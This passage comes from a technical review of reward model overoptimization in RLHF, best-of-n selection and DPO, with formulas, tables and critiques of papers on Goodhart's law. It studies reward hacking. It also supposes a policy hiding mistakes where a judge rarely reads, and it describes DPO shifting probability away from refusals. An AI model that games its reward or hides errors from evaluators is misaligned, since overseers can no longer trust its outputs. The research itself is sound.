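| One human solution | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
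| The human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three stylistic versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the design in the first row for mathematics. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can separate them by length or style without checking the reasoning. Rewriting the human solution removes much of that difference. Sampling from many models also tests the reward model on a wider range of mistakes than changing the style of a single answer does.

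Kim and colleagues found that γ was strongly related to the quality of the optimized policies, with an r² above 0.7 for PPO. The relationship is less surprising for best-of-n, because they also calculated γ from best-of-n on one of the same test sets. The benchmark that best predicted γ was not the best predictor of PPO's results, which also depend on the training algorithm and its settings. Measuring γ directly took more than 500,000 model evaluations per reward model, so a benchmark that predicts it with less computation would be useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly predicts the quality of the trained policy from several tests that take less computation.

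The simplest form of the distribution-shift hypothesis also suggests testing a reward model on responses from the model it will optimize. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tried this and found no consistent benefit. The rank correlation between test results and policy quality fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. This isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis, however, because the responses came from the model before optimization.

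The quality of the test responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a high-ranking response with a middling one, while for best-of-n they compared a middling response with a poor one. PPO moves the policy further, so it depends more on the reward model's accuracy among the best responses. This supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which the reward model needs to be accurate on the kinds of responses each method reaches, whichever model wrote them.

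### Errors that were there from the start

Distribution shift can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model misjudges some of the reference policy's own responses, as in Gans's example. The misjudged response becomes more common, which one can still call a shift, but the reward model's error does not depend on the response being new.

Retraining can also reduce such errors. When two different responses are drawn from Gans's best-of-8 policy, they are usually responses 1 and 3, so new labels would concentrate on the mistake. Successful retraining therefore does not show whether a mistake arose on unfamiliar responses or was already present on the reference policy's outputs.

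New labels don't help when the labels are wrong. Dubois and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred longer answers, and Wen and colleagues' hurried judges accepted programs that passed only simple tests. Retraining on more judgments from the same people would preserve these preferences and could strengthen them, because the reward model would learn them from more examples. The four-round experiment could not reveal this problem because its gold model both supplied the labels and defined true quality.

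## Which forms of Goodhart's law explain the decline?

Optimizing against a reward model can lower true quality through the model's errors on unfamiliar responses or through errors it already makes on familiar ones. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues apply all four to reward models.

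### Four ways for answer length to mislead

Regressional Goodhart happens because the proxy is noisy. A response with a very high score is usually better than average, but error has usually raised its score too. If a reward model treats length as a rough sign of quality, its highest-scoring responses will be both good and long, and they will be less good than their scores suggest.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to responses for which the earlier relationship between proxy and gold reward no longer holds. The reward model may be too simple to capture the true relationship, like the straight line in Ackermann and colleagues' example, which keeps giving longer responses higher rewards after quality has begun to fall. Or the relationship itself may change beyond the range of the training data. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have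 been better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation.

Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Manheim and Garrabrant note that regressional and extremal failures need only selection, while causal ones require an intervention. Best-of-n only selects from sampled answers, and the long ones it picks are still more informative on average. RL can teach a policy to pad, so causal errors should hurt RL more. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward peaked higher under RL than under best-of-n, which suggests that causal errors did not dominate there, although the two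 methods differ in other ways.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that manipulates the proxy for its own ends. For example, a policy might hide a mistake near the end of a long answer because it has learned that the judge rarely reads that far. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy and warned that their formulas may break down for policies that can.

### Normal noise alone cannot produce a peak

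The regressional case has an exact solution. Let X be the gold reward and Z an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero, and let the proxy reward be P = X + Z.

1. Because Z is independent of X, the covariance of X and P is Var(X), and the variance of P is Var(X) + Var(Z).
2. Let k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). The covariance of X − kP with P is then Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero.
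3. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. X − kP therefore averages zero whatever the value of P, and the expected gold reward at a proxy reward of p is kp.

If the means are not zero, k multiplies the proxy's excess over its average:

E[X | P = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, k is one half, so the gold reward gains half of what the proxy gains. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for any error distribution confined to a small range.

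Since k is positive, the gold reward should keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that it rose and then fell as the proxy increased, so either the noise was not of this kind or another form of Goodhart's law was involved.

### Reading α and β

Gao and colleagues suggest that regressional Goodhart affects α and extremal Goodhart affects mainly β. Their proxy rewards grew roughly in proportion to the distance d, so they interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

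In the normal model, if X and Z each have a variance of 1, the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, and a policy at distance d can raise it by at most 2d. The gold reward then rises by d, compared with 1.41d for a perfect proxy. Noise therefore lowers α from 1.41 to 1 and leaves β at zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term, and so the eventual fall, mainly to extremal Goodhart. They interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as greater robustness.

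The fitted curves and the shrinking β come from measurements, but linking them to particular forms of Goodhart's law is interpretation. None of these experiments varied the noise alone, or kept the policy within the reward model's training distribution, to see which coefficient changed.

Two details fit the interpretation poorly. First, a single α fitted every reward model size in RL, though larger reward models should be less noisy and so have a higher α. Second, Gao and colleagues had already rescaled their proxies to fit held-out comparisons, which should have removed much of the regressional gap. Multiplying a noisy proxy by the right constant makes it an unbiased forecast of the gold reward, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat. (Rescaling doesn't change which responses score highest, so it corrects the forecast but not the policy.) Any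 difference in slope that remained may have had another cause.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent noise can make gold reward peak and then decline if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay.

Suppose a policy keeps only responses whose proxy reward, which is true quality plus an error, exceeds a cutoff. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a response of quality 1 is 43 times as likely as a response of quality 0 to pass a cutoff of 4, and about 15,000 times as likely to pass a cutoff of 10. If the chance of an error larger than x is instead 1/x³, the better response is only 2.4 times as likely to pass the cutoff of 4, and 1.4 times as likely to pass the cutoff of 10. In this second case, as the cutoff rises, passing depends almost entirely on the error, and the average quality of the selected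 responses falls back to that of unselected ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out several such cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When quality has an upper limit and errors are exponential, average quality rises to a plateau. When errors follow a power law like the one above, it rises, peaks and drops back to its starting value. In their simulation of the power-law case, the proxy's correlation with quality was above 0.99 before optimization.

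*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a KL penalty may offer no protection against heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward. Suppose the reference policy's proxy rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1, and that the highest scores all come from reward model errors. The reference policy would then produce a response scoring above 1,000 once in a billion draws. A new policy could produce such responses once in 500 draws and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by about 3 points, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only 0.027 nats. If the proxy rewards were normal with the same spread, no policy within that KL divergence could gain more than about 0.2 points. True quality would barely change, because 499 responses in 500 would be the same as before. Raising the cutoff to 100,000 and producing such responses once in 50,000 draws gives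 the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0005 nats.

The paper proves that a policy can increase any heavy-tailed reward by an arbitrarily large amount at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It also proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

The researchers then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chatbot were approximately normal, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random strings were normal, and they included one outlier. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting, since using the best string in 1 percent of responses would require 13 nats of KL divergence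 and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the researchers inferred the shape of the error from the proxy reward instead of measuring it directly. They also could not rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models, which would directly explain Gao and colleagues' results.

### Errors that depend on quality

If the tails are light, independence is the remaining assumption to question. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from a dependence between error and quality.

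Some kinds of dependence do not produce a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case in which quality and error are jointly normal with covariance c. The average gold reward is still a straight line in the proxy reward, with slope

(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c).

The slope is positive whenever quality varies more than the error does. It can be negative if the error varies more and has a strong negative correlation with quality, but then the gold reward falls from the start.

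A peak can appear when the size of the errors depends on quality. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to middling ones, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Keeping only responses above a cutoff gives these results:

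| Cutoff on the proxy reward | Responses that pass | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.41 |

At a cutoff of 1, two in five of the selected responses are truly excellent. At a cutoff of 4, nearly all are middling responses with lucky errors. Average quality then creeps back up toward 1, the top of the middling range. (The paper gives the eventual average as 0, which is a mistake.)

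When a proxy's errors depend on quality, extreme selection on the proxy can lower average quality without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have a heavier tail for worse responses. Selection then favors the worst responses.

### Proxies that work only near the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes no assumption about tails or independence. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and reward hacking as optimization that leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes under normal driving. The optimized cars raised average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving but left other drivers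 waiting indefinitely. The same pattern appeared in all five of the paper's environments. In the language-model environment, RL without a penalty lowered the gold reward from 16.4 to 9.2.

They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With both rewards in units of their standard deviations under the reference policy, and r as their correlation there, the gain in true reward is at least

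(1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It is the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's responses, minus 1. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the new policy favors responses that are very rare under the reference policy.

In Gans's three-response example, where r is 0.88, the bound guarantees that best-of-4 raises true quality by at least 0.078, and the actual gain is 0.101. For best-of-100, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.299, and the actual loss is 0.277. The heavy-tailed policy that moved only 0.027 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 4,000, so the bound guarantees nothing about it.

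*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a highly capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. The paper proves that for unlimited optimization to be safe, the designer must put a minimum amount of information about the true reward into the proxy, and that this minimum grows as individual outcomes become harder to bring about. For example, suppose an agent aiming for any one outcome would succeed at most once in a million attempts, optimizing an unrelated objective yields an average true reward of about 0.01, and safety requires an average of at least 0.5. The proxy must then carry at least 2.3 million bits. A pairwise comparison provides at most one bit, so this would take about 26 times as many comparisons as the 90,000 in Gao and colleagues' main experiments.

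The theorem assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. Reward models are useful because they generalize, so the bound may greatly overstate what they need. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

Their other main result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization. However little information the designer can communicate, some proxy optimized to some strength does better than a policy chosen with no information. A KL penalty limits the optimization. The theorem supports the rising part of the curve but does not locate the peak. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that any particular reward model is one.

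### Measurements that could separate the forms

If gold reward declines as proxy reward rises, the reward model's error can't be just independent normal noise. A fall below the reference policy's average rules out every kind of independent error, at least when optimization works by favoring higher scores. Independent error helps good and bad responses equally, so a better response is always at least as likely to be selected, and the average cannot fall. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, gold reward fell far below the reference policy's average. But RL can also damage a policy in ways unrelated to the reward model's errors, so the same result under best-of-n would be stronger evidence against independent error.

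Researchers studying tails should examine the error itself, which they can calculate directly in experiments with a gold model because every response has both a proxy and a gold score. But even the top response of 16,000 samples corresponds to a best-of-n policy with a KL divergence of less than 9 nats from the reference policy, while some RL runs exceed 200 nats. An apparently light tail in the samples is therefore weak evidence about the responses those runs produce.

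Researchers can use answer length to separate causal from extremal errors. If the causal explanation is right, padding existing answers without adding information will raise the proxy reward but not the gold reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes verbosity as correlated with high scores but not causally connected to success, and a padding test could check this for a given reward model. To test the extremal explanation, researchers can compare how gold reward varies with length before and after optimization. If longer answers are better within the reference policy's range but worse beyond it, the reward model has extrapolated too far. Both tests require a gold standard that doesn't itself favor length, as Dubois and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

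## What happens when the best of many samples is chosen?

Best-of-n can lower true quality without changing the policy's weights, because it changes which of the policy's responses is returned. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. A larger n is like adding bidders, because it gives the reward model more chances to overrate a response.

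Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reduce the problem to a single curve. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses at proxy rank u, where u is the share of the policy's responses that score lower. The average gold reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ moves toward the top ranks as n grows. At n = 64, 47 percent of it lies in the top 1 percent. An extra sample changes the choice only if it beats the best one so far, so whether going from n to n + 1 helps or hurts depends mainly on whether Q rises or falls around the top 1/n of ranks. Gui and colleagues prove that V never has more turning points than Q. If higher-ranked responses are always at least as good on average, increasing n never lowers V.

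### Why a decline can take thousands of samples

The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only like log n, so gold reward may not decline until n is very large. Suppose a reward model misjudges only the 1 in 1,000 responses that it scores highest. Best-of-32 returns one of those responses 3 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63 percent of the time. A gold reward curve that is still rising at n = 32 is therefore weak evidence about n = 1,000.

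A small average error doesn't rule out such a flaw. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the worst-case loss from best-of-n grows at least in proportion to ε√n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. For example, a reward model can misjudge responses with a total probability of 3/n by ε√(n/3), be right about all others, and still have a root-mean-square error of only ε. Best-of-n then has at least a 95 percent chance of drawing a misjudged response.

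### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues call the strength of selection at the peak the hacking threshold. For best-of-n, it is a value of n. In their toy example, the gold reward of a response at proxy rank u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best responses sit at about the 92nd percentile and the very highest-scoring ones are worthless. Best-of-n then has an average gold reward proportional to

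n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)).

On a scale where the best possible response scores 1, the gold reward is 0.19 for a single sample. It peaks at 0.68 when the best of 12 or 13 samples is chosen, at a KL divergence of only about 1.6 nats from the reference policy, and falls back to 0.19 by 156 samples.

Their main theorem is that, as selection strengthens, the gold reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem applies to methods in which stronger selection always shifts probability from lower proxy ranks to higher ones, as best-of-n does, and it requires the gold reward to be bounded. The gold reward can therefore only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how it changes with proxy rank at the two ends of the scale.

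| Shape of the gold reward curve | Among the lowest-ranked responses | Among the highest-ranked responses |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Gold reward rises with rank | Gold reward rises with rank |
| Rise, then fall | Rises | Falls |
| Fall, then rise | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

Khalaf and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that reward hacking is inevitable, but it allows gold reward to rise steadily, so it doesn't show that gold reward must fall.

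The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose that the only acceptable responses are those between the 90th and 99th percentiles of proxy reward and those above the 99.99th. A single draw is acceptable 9 percent of the time. The rate is 71 percent for best-of-25, about 10 percent for best-of-1,000, and almost 100 percent for best-of-100,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a rule about a fixed function to one that changes with n. Gui and colleagues' result gives the missing condition, that Q itself must change direction at most once.

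The table also needs a qualification, because best-of-2 can already be worse than a single draw. A single draw is equally likely to have any proxy rank, while best-of-2 favors higher ranks. This lowers gold reward if gold reward rises with proxy rank only among the lowest-ranked tenth of responses and falls steadily after that.

### Choosing how strongly to select

Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves for the n at which

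∫₀¹ Q(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Because log u averages −1/n among the responses that best-of-n selects, this equation holds exactly when gold reward and log u are uncorrelated among those responses. Selected responses that rank higher have higher gold reward on average when n is below the peak, and lower gold reward when n is above it. Developers would do this calibration once, using a stronger judge or known correct answers as the gold standard. If Q rises and falls several times, the solution may be a lower peak or even a trough.

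The number of samples is a coarse control because it can change only in whole steps. Best-of-Poisson sampling replaces it with a continuous parameter, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and uses the result as n in best-of-n sampling. The chance that every draw ranks below u is u × exp(−μ(1 − u)), so μ alone determines the distribution. If ranks serve as the proxy reward, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the ideal KL-penalized policy to reach the same average proxy reward. It can therefore approximate the policy that RL with a KL penalty aims for, without any training.

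Soft best-of-n instead keeps n fixed and picks one of the samples with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). A λ of zero makes every sample equally likely, and a very large λ approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, using a proxy whose highest scores they had deliberately made wrong. When they reversed the scores of only the top 5 percent of responses, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10 percent better than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onward. The reversed scores should start to matter at about that point, since best-of-50 selects from the top 5 percent 92 percent of the time.

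They then trained 44-million-parameter proxies on a gold model's labels, following Coste and colleagues, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In runs where the gold reward rose and then fell, tuning n, μ or λ recovered the peak. Some proxies disagreed with the gold model so badly that it was best not to select at all. Khalaf and colleagues later reported similar benefits on two question-answering benchmarks with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. These gains depend on tuning with gold labels, while the ordinary best-of-n baseline used the n set by the experiment, without tuning.

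### Measured peaks

Researchers at OpenAI saw the decline before Gao and colleagues measured it systematically. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They also trained a verifier, a reward model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They labeled the training solutions by final answer alone, so some solutions with faulty reasoning counted as correct.

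With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of solutions sampled per problem increased to 400 (5.0 nats), then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger searches find more solutions that fool the verifier. They used 100 solutions by default, which gave most of the benefit, and found that letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer improved accuracy further.

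Weaker verifiers stop helping much earlier. *V-STaR* (2024) compared two ways of training a verifier, and one of them could not use more than 4 candidates effectively on GSM8K. The better verifier beat majority voting, which returns the most common answer, but its lead began to shrink slightly beyond 64 candidates. Li, Cao and colleagues found in *Fixing the Broken Compass* that selecting with a reward model sometimes did worse than majority voting and could lower accuracy on easy questions. If a policy answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time, 32 samples include at least one wrong answer 81 percent of the time. Majority voting would almost never return a wrong answer in this case, but selecting with a reward model returns one whenever the model scores it highest.

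The sharpest recent declines come from Yu, Wu and Block's *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). They ran best-of-n for n from 1 to 512, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the policy. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased with each of the three small reward models they tried. They also tested MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

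Yu and colleagues blame distribution shift. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the policy's ordinary responses to GSM8K's training problems, so a large prediction error marks an unfamiliar response. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

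| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline on every task but did not remove it, although Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with n. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best, so using the reward model made results worse. This supports the idea that reward models fail on unusual responses, but typical responses may also be better for other reasons. For example, the GSM8K prompt required the final answer in a fixed format, and caution favored responses that followed it. Some of the decline in accuracy may therefore come from responses that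 didn't follow the format.

### Soft selection or fewer samples?

Soft best-of-n and a smaller n both limit how far selection moves toward the top ranks. Gui and colleagues compared them using public data with 32 responses per prompt. On half of the prompts, they checked whether the top eighth of responses was worse than average and, if so, chose a cap on n. They measured accuracy on the other half.

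Over all 65 combinations of task and reward model, the cap gained 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32 and a soft best-of-n based on ranks gained 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance. In the six combinations where the top eighth was worse than average, both methods gained about 9 points. The cap generates fewer responses, so soft selection has little advantage when developers have the labels to choose a good n.

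Soft selection can also involve a trade-off when quality has several dimensions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested four values of λ on robot-control models with n = 75. No value was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of reward model error. The paper calls the benefit of soft selection "a modest mitigation."

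### How common is a decline?

At the sample counts people typically use, such as 16 in Dubois and colleagues' experiments or 100 in Cobbe and colleagues', a decline seems uncommon when the reward model suits the task. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short programs. Correctness rose and then clearly fell in only one combination, peaking at n = 2 and losing 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, selection lowered correctness from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points at n = 32. All four involved programming, and one used a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the decline.

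They also generated 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter policy and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight accuracy curves had a statistically supported decline. When one reward model saw only the answers to MATH-500, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6.0 points by n = 256. That decline mostly disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the changed input format may have contributed more to it than the missing information did.

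These results seem to conflict with the declines Yu and colleagues found on the same two benchmarks. Yu and colleagues used a smaller policy, smaller reward models and twice as many samples, so the experiments don't show which difference mattered. They do show that a benchmark's peak depends on the policy and reward model used with it.

Ordinary accuracy was a better warning here than in the experiments on RL and mixed benchmarks. Gui and colleagues found that the share of response pairs a reward model ranked correctly, on the same task and policy, was nearly as good as their measure of the top ranks at predicting where a cap would help. Both measures need labels. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives a warning from proxy scores alone, treating best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. Suppose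 half of all answers are correct, and that scores are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. About 69 percent of answers that score 1 are correct, but only 14 percent of those that score 4 are, because extreme scores are more common among incorrect answers.

The method assumes that scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, since the distribution of scores alone does not show which answers are correct. It may not work when incorrect answers score higher on average. Gui and colleagues tested a simpler label-free signal, the spread of the highest scores, and it did worse than chance at predicting where a cap would help.

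The effect of a biased reward model could be even harder to detect than that of an inaccurate one. Suppose developers monitor best-of-n with a weaker scorer W whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality T, and that both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Selecting on W improves T half as much as it improves W. A reward model that scores responses by 2W − T favors the worse of two responses when their W scores are nearly tied. Selecting on it improves W 87 percent as much as selecting on W does, but doesn't improve T at all. Developers would see a slightly smaller improvement in W and no sign that true quality had stopped improving.

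Even with perfect labels, an experiment measures the curve only up to the largest n tested. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the reward model's errors had a tail only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, and best-of-n was still improving at n = 512. But their theory implies that average quality must eventually fall back to its starting value, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case.

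## Does overoptimization occur without an explicit reward model?

Best-of-n needs a reward model to choose among responses, but direct alignment algorithms such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the policy directly on preference pairs. This takes less compute than RL because the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. True quality still rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and the peak often comes early in training.

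### The reward inside the policy

DPO starts from the exponential formula in Gans's example. For a reward r and a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy π gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the reference policy. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, its implicit reward, which is high for responses that the policy gives more often than the reference policy did. The constant cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so the difference can go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. If annotators chose response W over response L, the loss is

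log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = β[log(π(W)/π₀(W)) − log(π(L)/π₀(L))].

An ordinary reward model minimizes the same loss, with a difference in scores in place of m.

Developers choose this β, which is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' fitted curves that describes how fast the harm grows. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that it both weights the KL penalty and scales the policy's confidence as a judge of pairs. To give W an 88 percent chance of winning, m must equal 2. With β = 0.5, the policy must multiply the reference policy's odds of W against L by 55. With β = 0.1, it must multiply them by 485 million, for example by making each of W's 100 tokens 22 percent more likely. A smaller β therefore means a weaker pull toward the reference policy.

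Two other direct alignment algorithms use the same m with different losses. Identity preference optimization (IPO) minimizes (m − 1)², and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) minimizes the larger of 0 and 1 − m. DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows, while SLiC's stops falling at m = 1 and IPO's rises beyond that point.

### The same rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with each of the three losses on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of β to produce a range of KL divergences. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and each policy's win rate served as its gold reward.

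Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased under all three losses. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these curves well, but not clearly better than the alternatives, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for any particular formula. With only 256 prompts, the overall pattern is also more reliable than any single data point.

Performance often peaked early. Policies weakly constrained to stay close to the reference policy did best after training on about a quarter of the data (23,000 pairs), then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. Rafailov and colleagues saved only four evenly spaced checkpoints before the end of each run, so some peaks may have come earlier.

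*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same timing in a test with a gold reward model. The 8-billion-parameter gold model, which agreed with people on 75 percent of validation comparisons, labeled the summaries used to train 3-billion-parameter policies and evaluated the results. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the modified versions tested peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data, then declined as KL divergence rose.

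In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, IPO resisted overoptimization better than the other losses and reached lower KL divergences at the same β. The 1-billion-parameter policies moved much further from the reference policy than larger ones did, and their performance began to decline almost immediately, while the largest policy trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly moved the peak in gold reward, but that larger reward models resisted overoptimization. These results need not conflict, because a policy trained with DPO is also its own reward model, so enlarging it enlarges both.

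### Why correcting for length did not help

DPO policies tend to write longer and longer answers because annotators often prefer long ones. Rafailov and colleagues tested a version of DPO that corrects for length on the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The correction changed the win rate at each KL divergence but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

Response length influences the implicit reward. Length alone explained much more of the variation in that reward for the 1-billion-parameter policy than for the larger ones. The researchers suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies on simple features. If one such feature is removed, the policy can still exploit others.

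The choice of judge also affects whether a length correction seems to work. On a dialogue dataset, Nguyen and colleagues found that length-corrected DPO beat the dataset's preferred responses 83.9 percent of the time according to a reward model, against 81.8 percent for ordinary DPO. With a GPT-4-family judge, ordinary DPO did better, winning 71.1 percent of the time against 58.0 percent for the corrected version.

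### Probability can move to responses nobody compared

A reward model can overrate a response that the policy has started to give. DPO has no reward model to make that mistake, but it also has nothing that checks the new response. Its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the dataset compares just two of them. These two policies have exactly the same DPO loss, because both make the chosen response nine times as likely as the rejected one:

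| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Response not in the dataset | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Policy B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Policy B almost always gives a response that no annotator has seen. DPO's derivation rules this out by assuming that the data cover every possible response, but real datasets cover only a tiny fraction. Rafailov and colleagues prove that when the data leave the policy underdetermined in this way, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while assigning probability to unseen responses. Contradictory labels are one way to meet the conditions of their proof.

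The proof shows only that training could end at such a policy. To see whether it does, they trained a small neural network to choose one of three actions at each of three steps, which allows 27 sequences. They first taught it three example sequences and then trained it on a single preference between two of them. With each loss, much of the probability moved to a few sequences the network had never seen, and the probability of the sequences in the preference pair often fell. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results, as one would expect if many solutions fit the data equally well.

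Language models can fail in the same way. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) studies a task with a required output format, which makes some failures easy to check without a judge. DPO with a low β did not reliably keep the format on unfamiliar prompts. RL did better because it penalized every badly formatted response the policy produced.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that DPO can move probability from preferred responses to ones with the opposite meaning. This could make a model less safe even when the preferred responses in its training data are refusals of unsafe requests. The failure was most likely when the preferred and rejected responses were similar, and removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented it.

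### Why the pull toward the reference policy weakens

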